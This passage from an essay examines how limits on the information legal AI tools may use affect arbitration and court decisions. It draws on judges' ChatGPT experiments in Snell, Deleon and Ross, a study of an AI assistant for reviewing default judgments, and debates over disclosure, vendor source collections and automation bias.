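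The AAA's general guidance for arbitrators is broader and calls for them to disclose their use of AI tools to the parties, according to Bloomberg Government. The European guidelines from CEPEJ go further and would let parties know which parts of a decision AI had helped with. But the homeowner could know that an arbitrator used a tool, or that it helped with the section on damages, and still not know whether the tool had read the settlement email.

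It would be more useful to give the parties a list of the documents and search results that entered the model's context, the model's name and version, and whether web search was on. They should get this before the decision if possible, because they could then correct a mistake or respond to an outside fact without having to get an award overturned. They may also need it early to preserve their right to object. In England, a party who takes part in an arbitration without raising an objection they could reasonably have discovered may be unable to raise it later.

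A full log would reveal more than the inputs, because an arbitrator's questions to a model can show which arguments they found weak and what result they were considering. In the Quebec judgment, the court stresses that arbitrators must keep their deliberations secret. To protect that secrecy, a court could give the parties the list of inputs but withhold the questions and drafts. If a party then had a specific reason to suspect a breach, an independent examiner could read the full log and report only whether it contained forbidden information.

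Even a strict rule is hard to enforce without some disclosure. In January 2026, the California Senate approved a bill that would bar arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI, and sent it to the Assembly. A party who wanted to rely on such a law would first have to find out what the arbitrator had asked the AI to do.

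## What is lost when information is withheld?

Even a perfectly enforced limit can make a decision worse, because some of what it keeps out is useful. A system that used only the builder's file couldn't decide the case, because the file doesn't explain what tile adhesive is for or what people ordinarily mean by "defective". Judges bring this knowledge with them, and the law expects them to. A model gets it from training, along with the outside prices that the tribunal wants to exclude.

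### What does "landscaping" mean?

A well-known argument for using that knowledge comes from Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, in his concurrence (a separate opinion that agrees with the result) in the Eleventh Circuit case *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.* (2024). James Snell had installed a ground-level trampoline for a client, someone was hurt, and Snell wanted his insurer to cover the lawsuit. Coverage seemed to depend on whether the work was "landscaping", which the policy didn't define.

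Newsom first looked up "landscaping" in dictionaries. One described it as altering the plant cover, while another included reshaping the ground and adding ornamental features. He then had a clerk ask ChatGPT for the word's ordinary meaning. Its definition covered practical changes as well as decorative ones, and gave paths, fences and water features as examples. When the clerk asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline was landscaping, ChatGPT answered yes. Google's Bard said it depended on the definition. The court ruled against Snell on other grounds, because he had told the insurer he did no work on recreational equipment.

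Courts usually read undefined words as ordinary people use them, and Newsom argued that models can help because they learn from an enormous amount of everyday writing. A limit that removed this knowledge would make the model useless for this task. Newsom later decided he should have asked only the general question. That would also have kept the disputed facts out of the prompt, so the answer couldn't depend on how the clerk described the trampoline.

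Newsom tested the idea further in the Eleventh Circuit's *United States v. Deleon* (2024), a sentencing case that involved the phrase "physically restrained". He asked three models ten times each for the phrase's ordinary meaning. The wording varied, but the answers consistently involved physical force, either by touch or with an object such as handcuffs. He found the variation reassuring, because ordinary people would also give slightly different definitions.

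That comparison is weaker than it looks. Ten answers from one model differ because the software picks words partly at random, so the variation shows how settled that model's answer is, not how much speakers differ. The three models also probably learned from much of the same internet text, so their agreement is weaker evidence. Newsom himself worried that this text leaves out people who write little online, and he proposed using models only alongside dictionaries. Losey (2024), in *Eleventh Circuit Judge Admits to Using ChatGPT to Help Decide a Case*, reprinted the *Snell* concurrence with comments, and his only complaint was that it didn't go further. Colorado Lawyer's *The Plain and Ordinary Meaning of Insurance Contracts* (2026) is more cautious and still treats it as an open question whether courts can use models this way.

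### A dog in a hot car

Facts about the world cause more trouble than the meanings of words. *Ross v. United States* (D.C. Court of Appeals, 2025) concerned Niya Ross, who left her dog in a parked car for about an hour and 20 minutes on a 98°F (37°C) day, with all four windows open a few inches. Firefighters removed the dog partway through that time. A trial judge convicted Ross of animal cruelty, although nobody had measured the temperature inside the car.

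Two of the three appeal judges reversed the conviction. They accepted that a judge or juror may use common sense to interpret evidence, but not to replace it. The common knowledge that parked cars can get dangerously hot doesn't establish how hot this car became. It may have been in the shade, and an animal control officer testified that Cinnamon "looked fine".

Judge Deahl dissented, writing that people who decide facts are not "tabula rasa bots" and may draw on what they already know. The same officer had also testified that a longer stay in the car could have been fatal. Deahl asked ChatGPT whether leaving a dog in a car under these conditions was harmful, and it gave a clear yes. When he asked about a German shepherd left outside for five hours at 25°F, it answered that this depended on several factors. The court had reversed a conviction on those facts in an older case, so both answers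 matched his view of the law.

The majority tried the same method on another of the court's decisions. In that case, the court had held that a jury couldn't be sure a stolen ten-year-old Dodge was worth $1,000, because the jury had no evidence of the car's mileage or maintenance. ChatGPT put the value at $3,000 to $5,000. Deahl replied that when he asked whether the car was worth more than $1,000 "beyond a reasonable doubt", the answer was that it depended. The two answers don't contradict each other, because the questions were different, but each judge's phrasing of the prompt clearly made a big difference. Deahl's question about the dog had mentioned the open windows but not the possible shade.

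Deahl conceded that ChatGPT is a poor guide to what everybody knows, since it can also name the forty-first element in the periodic table. He argued more narrowly that common knowledge should at least be true, so a model might expose a false assumption. The majority used web pages similarly. It cited a US Department of Energy page stating that air under trees can be up to 25°F cooler than air above nearby blacktop. It offered no opinion on whether the figure was right, and used it only to show that a confident assumption about the car might be wrong.

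Outside information can therefore raise a doubt without becoming evidence, provided the court then decides on the evidence or asks the parties for more. In the builder's case, the system could use its general knowledge that tiles come loose when adhesive fails. It shouldn't assume that this adhesive failed, or that $9,000 is too much for this floor, since the surveyor might have a good explanation for the price. It also shouldn't rely on a disputed generalisation, such as how long solar panels last, unless it is in evidence.

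### The law that nobody mentioned

Some US states bar unlicensed builders from suing for payment, as California generally does. Suppose an unlicensed builder sues in one of these states and neither side mentions the rule. A system allowed to read only the parties' submissions would miss a point that could decide the case.

The usual reasons for an input limit are weaker for law than for facts. Judges may research the law themselves, and they have a duty to apply it correctly. American lawyers must also tell the court about controlling authority directly against them if the other side has missed it. But that safeguard fails if the builder's lawyer hasn't found the rule or the builder has no lawyer. A court could therefore restrict facts tightly and let the system search the law much more widely, but it should still invite comments on anything important the search finds.

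Whether a particular builder has a licence is a question of fact, even if the answer is in a public register. The tribunal shouldn't let the AI system look it up and use the result without telling the parties. The tribunal can ask the builder to produce the licence, and then both sides can respond.

*The Dawn of the "AI Judge"?* (Browning, 2025) describes two opposing views of how much AI help a judge should accept. Richard Re, a law professor, argues that AI could suggest counterarguments and do research that the parties overlooked. A 2023 ethics opinion from West Virginia allows judges to use AI for research but never to reach a decision. It says a judge who uses AI to help with drafting should decide the result first and then give it to the program. This protects the judge's independence, but a program given the result in advance is less likely to produce the argument against it.

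Leaving out too much information can be a legal error. In April 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court reversed a D.C. court's ruling about a police stop in *District of Columbia v. R.W.* According to Law360's *Justice Jackson Faults Quick Reversal In DC Stop Case*, the justices faulted the lower court for excluding relevant facts from an analysis that should have considered all the circumstances together. They thought the panicked flight of R.W.'s companions, combined with his own actions, strongly suggested that he was hiding something. Software that screens documents one at a time could make a similar mistake. For example, an email about an adhesive delivery might look irrelevant until someone reads it alongside a surveyor's report.

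### When only one side turns up

In an adversarial system, the parties are supposed to find the useful facts, and each has a reason to look for what the other left out. This works badly when one of them is absent. In Los Angeles, only 6% of people sued over debts respond, according to Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*. When someone doesn't respond, the court can enter a default judgment, and the creditor wins without a contest. Before that, court attorneys spend about four minutes per case checking more than a dozen legal requirements.

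The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted default judgment to companies that buy old debts. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment, such as a claim filed too late. In 10%, the company asked for too much money, and 32% contained errors that the company should have corrected before judgment. A case could have more than one kind of problem. All the evidence for these findings was already in the court's files.

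The researchers built an assistant that works from the case file. For each requirement, it retrieves up to ten pages, extracts quotations, checks that they appear in the file, and recommends whether to accept the case on that point. The researchers had 66 law students review cases with or without it. Students who used the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took about 26% less time. In the 18 reviews where the company had asked for too much, students with the assistant caught the problem 17 times and those without it 11 times.

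An AI assistant that may use only the case file can help an absent defendant if nobody would otherwise read the file properly. But the file contains only what the debt buyer submitted. If the defendant has already paid, or the debt buyer has sued the wrong person, the assistant may find nothing wrong.

Inquisitorial systems give the judge more responsibility for finding what is missing. Germany's Code of Criminal Procedure, for example, requires the court to take evidence on every fact that matters to its decision, whether or not anyone asks. In *Sims v. Apfel* (2000), four U.S. Supreme Court justices described American Social Security hearings as also inquisitorial, with a judge who must develop the arguments for and against granting benefits. A tool that considered only the claimant's submissions would suit that judge badly, because the most important document might be a medical record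 that the claimant didn't know to request.

Even an inquisitorial judge can't decide a case using research the parties haven't seen. In French civil cases, judges may rely only on material that the parties were able to debate, and they must invite comments before basing a decision on a legal point that the parties didn't raise. The inquisitorial and adversarial traditions disagree much more about who may add to the record than about whether the parties may respond to it.

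A tribunal could borrow from both by giving two systems different limits. One would search widely and produce only questions for the parties, such as "Did the builder have a licence?" The other would draft the decision from the record after the parties had replied. Asking is not neutral, because the licence question can only help the homeowner, and a judge trained in the adversarial tradition might feel uncomfortable asking it. The tribunal would also have to keep the first system's search results away from the second, or outside facts would still reach the draft.

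### Who chooses the sources?

Every approved collection reflects somebody's choices, as Newsom pointed out about dictionaries in *Snell*. Editors decide which words and senses to include, and judges rarely explain why they chose a particular dictionary, yet they treat dictionaries as neutral. Newsom quoted a warning from Justice Antonin Scalia and the lexicographer Bryan Garner that two editors might have put a dictionary together hastily and cheaply. He thought that using models might involve no more discretion than using dictionaries, although he admitted that a judge could look for a model that gave the desired answer.

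A vendor often chooses which sources a legal AI system can use. Learned Hand promises "verified legal authorities", and the American Arbitration Association mentions "defined corpora" without identifying them. A party can't tell from either phrase whether the collection includes last month's appeal decisions or the state's licensing law.

The instructions that accompany a collection also affect what an AI system finds in it. The Los Angeles debt assistant checks seven requirements that legal experts chose with judges and court attorneys. It won't flag a defect outside those seven, even if the evidence is on the first page. The list also has to change with the law. Worledge and colleagues report that several judges were considering a stricter reading of the hearsay rules, and they acknowledge that dependence on software could make such changes harder to adopt.

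If vendors published a list of the sources in a legal collection and the date of its last update, lawyers could check the collection before relying on it. Vendors may regard the full contents as a trade secret, but a list of courts, statutes and dates would reveal much less. In an individual case, parties who receive the list of documents given to the model could ask for additions. If the tribunal refused, it could give a short reason, which a party could challenge later.

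People can object to a document on the list much more easily than they can notice that one is missing. A homeowner without a lawyer won't ask for a licensing statute they have never heard of. The system could help by reporting the questions on which it found nothing, since "no authority found on licensing" might prompt someone to look elsewhere.

Publishing the prompts helps too. Newsom recommended disclosing every question and answer, and Deahl printed his in *Ross*, which let the majority test his method on the Dodge. But the judges had this exchange in their final opinions, so Ross and the prosecutors apparently first saw it when they learned the result.

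### Do people check less when a tool promises limits?

A tool that advertises a closed set of sources may also make its users less careful. The American Bar Association's July 2024 guidance to lawyers on generative AI, Formal Opinion 512, comes close to encouraging this. According to LawSites' *In First Ethics Ruling on Gen AI* (2024), the opinion says that a tool designed for legal practice, or for a discrete task such as generating ideas, "may require less independent verification or review", particularly when a lawyer's past experience with the tool gives a reasonable basis for relying on it.

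National Law Review's *The American Bar Association and Mississippi Bar Are Giving Lawyers Flawed AI Guidance* (2026) objects that past experience with an AI tool is a weak basis for relying on it, because vendors keep changing their models and settings. The ABA opinion itself calls these tools "a rapidly moving target" and cites the Stanford study in which specialised research tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. Mississippi's bar nevertheless copied the opinion's sentence about past experience into its own guidance. The article recommends that lawyers verify according to risk, and treat anything that could affect a client's rights as unverified until somebody has confirmed it.

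The opinion is sensible about low-stakes work, because nobody needs to verify a list of ideas as carefully as a citation. The danger is that a user will read "designed for lawyers" as "already checked". Suppose a general chatbot gets 6% of its statements wrong, and a suspicious reader misses 5% of those errors. A legal tool gets only 2% wrong, but its readers trust it and miss 20% of the errors. The share of statements that are wrong and go unnoticed is then:

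General chatbot: 6% × 5% = 0.3%

Legal tool: 2% × 20% = 0.4%

These figures are invented, but they show how a more accurate tool can lead to more uncaught mistakes. If it makes a third as many errors as a less accurate tool, but readers miss more than three times as large a share of its errors, more errors go uncaught in total.

Evidence that automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated systems, occurs in courts is mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the bias persists with AI, including in medical diagnosis, and that its size varies with the task, the interface and the user's accountability. In older research on aviation and monitoring, people also overlooked problems that an automated system had failed to flag. This is especially relevant to a closed collection, where the worst failure may be a missing case that produces no warning.

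Studies of judges are more reassuring. *Man and machine* (2026) reviews research on risk scores, which predict whether a defendant will reoffend or miss court. In the first randomised trial in a working court, judges followed the scores' recommendations 70% of the time, and their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges without the scores. Several studies found that judges often overrode the advice, and one found that its influence declined over time. The review concludes that the evidence so far doesn't suggest over-reliance. This may not hold for legal research memos, because a judge can compare a risk score with an impression of the defendant, but a memo may be the judge's only source on a point of law.

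The debt study tested something closer to a legal AI tool. The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that unassisted students had avoided. The gains were larger than these losses, perhaps because every recommendation came with a highlighted quotation that the students could check quickly. But the students were new to the work and had up to ten minutes per case instead of the court's four.

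Nobody seems to have tested directly whether lawyers or judges check a draft less carefully when they are told that the AI tool was restricted to verified sources. Researchers could give them identical drafts and tell only half of them about the restriction. If that half missed more errors, telling reviewers about the restriction would itself be doing harm. *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (2026) points to Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires that people overseeing high-risk systems remain aware of automation bias. Awareness may help, but planting a few known errors in drafts would show whether reviewers were still reading carefully.

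### What the loss buys

Evidence law has long deliberately kept some useful information from courts. Lawyer-client privilege can hide a conversation that would reveal the truth, because without it people would speak less openly to their lawyers. The settlement rule causes a similar loss by barring the tribunal from using the $30,000 offer to set the amount.

Comparing an AI system's limits with the rules of evidence can justify only exclusions that somebody chose for a reason. The settlement rule has a stated purpose and written exceptions. If an approved collection lacks the licensing statute because a vendor forgot to update it, the omission benefits nobody. A court that relies on the comparison should be able to give a similar reason for each important exclusion.

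A better reason to limit the facts a tribunal may use is that the parties have a right to answer them. The web pages in *Ross* looked helpful, but as the majority noted, testing at trial might have debunked them. A tribunal that wants an outside fact can usually get it by asking the parties, so the limit often delays the tribunal without depriving it of the fact. The delay matters in a fast procedure such as the AI Arbitrator's, where the award is normally due within days of the parties' final comments.

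Limits also make a case more predictable. If the homeowner knows that the decision will rest on a fixed set of documents, they can concentrate on answering those instead of guessing what a system might find about tile prices on the web. This matters most to people without lawyers, who are least able to prepare for everything.

Privacy is another reason for limits, since a system that could search freely might bring the homeowner's debts, health or old social media posts into a dispute about tiles. Information can also leak out. In his concurrence in *Ross*, Judge Howard imagined a judge who uploads briefs to an AI tool that trains on its users' data. Howard's court announces which judges will hear an appeal only a week before the argument, so an early upload could reveal that the judge was on the panel. A web search about the builder and his adhesive also reveals to the search company what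 the tribunal is considering.
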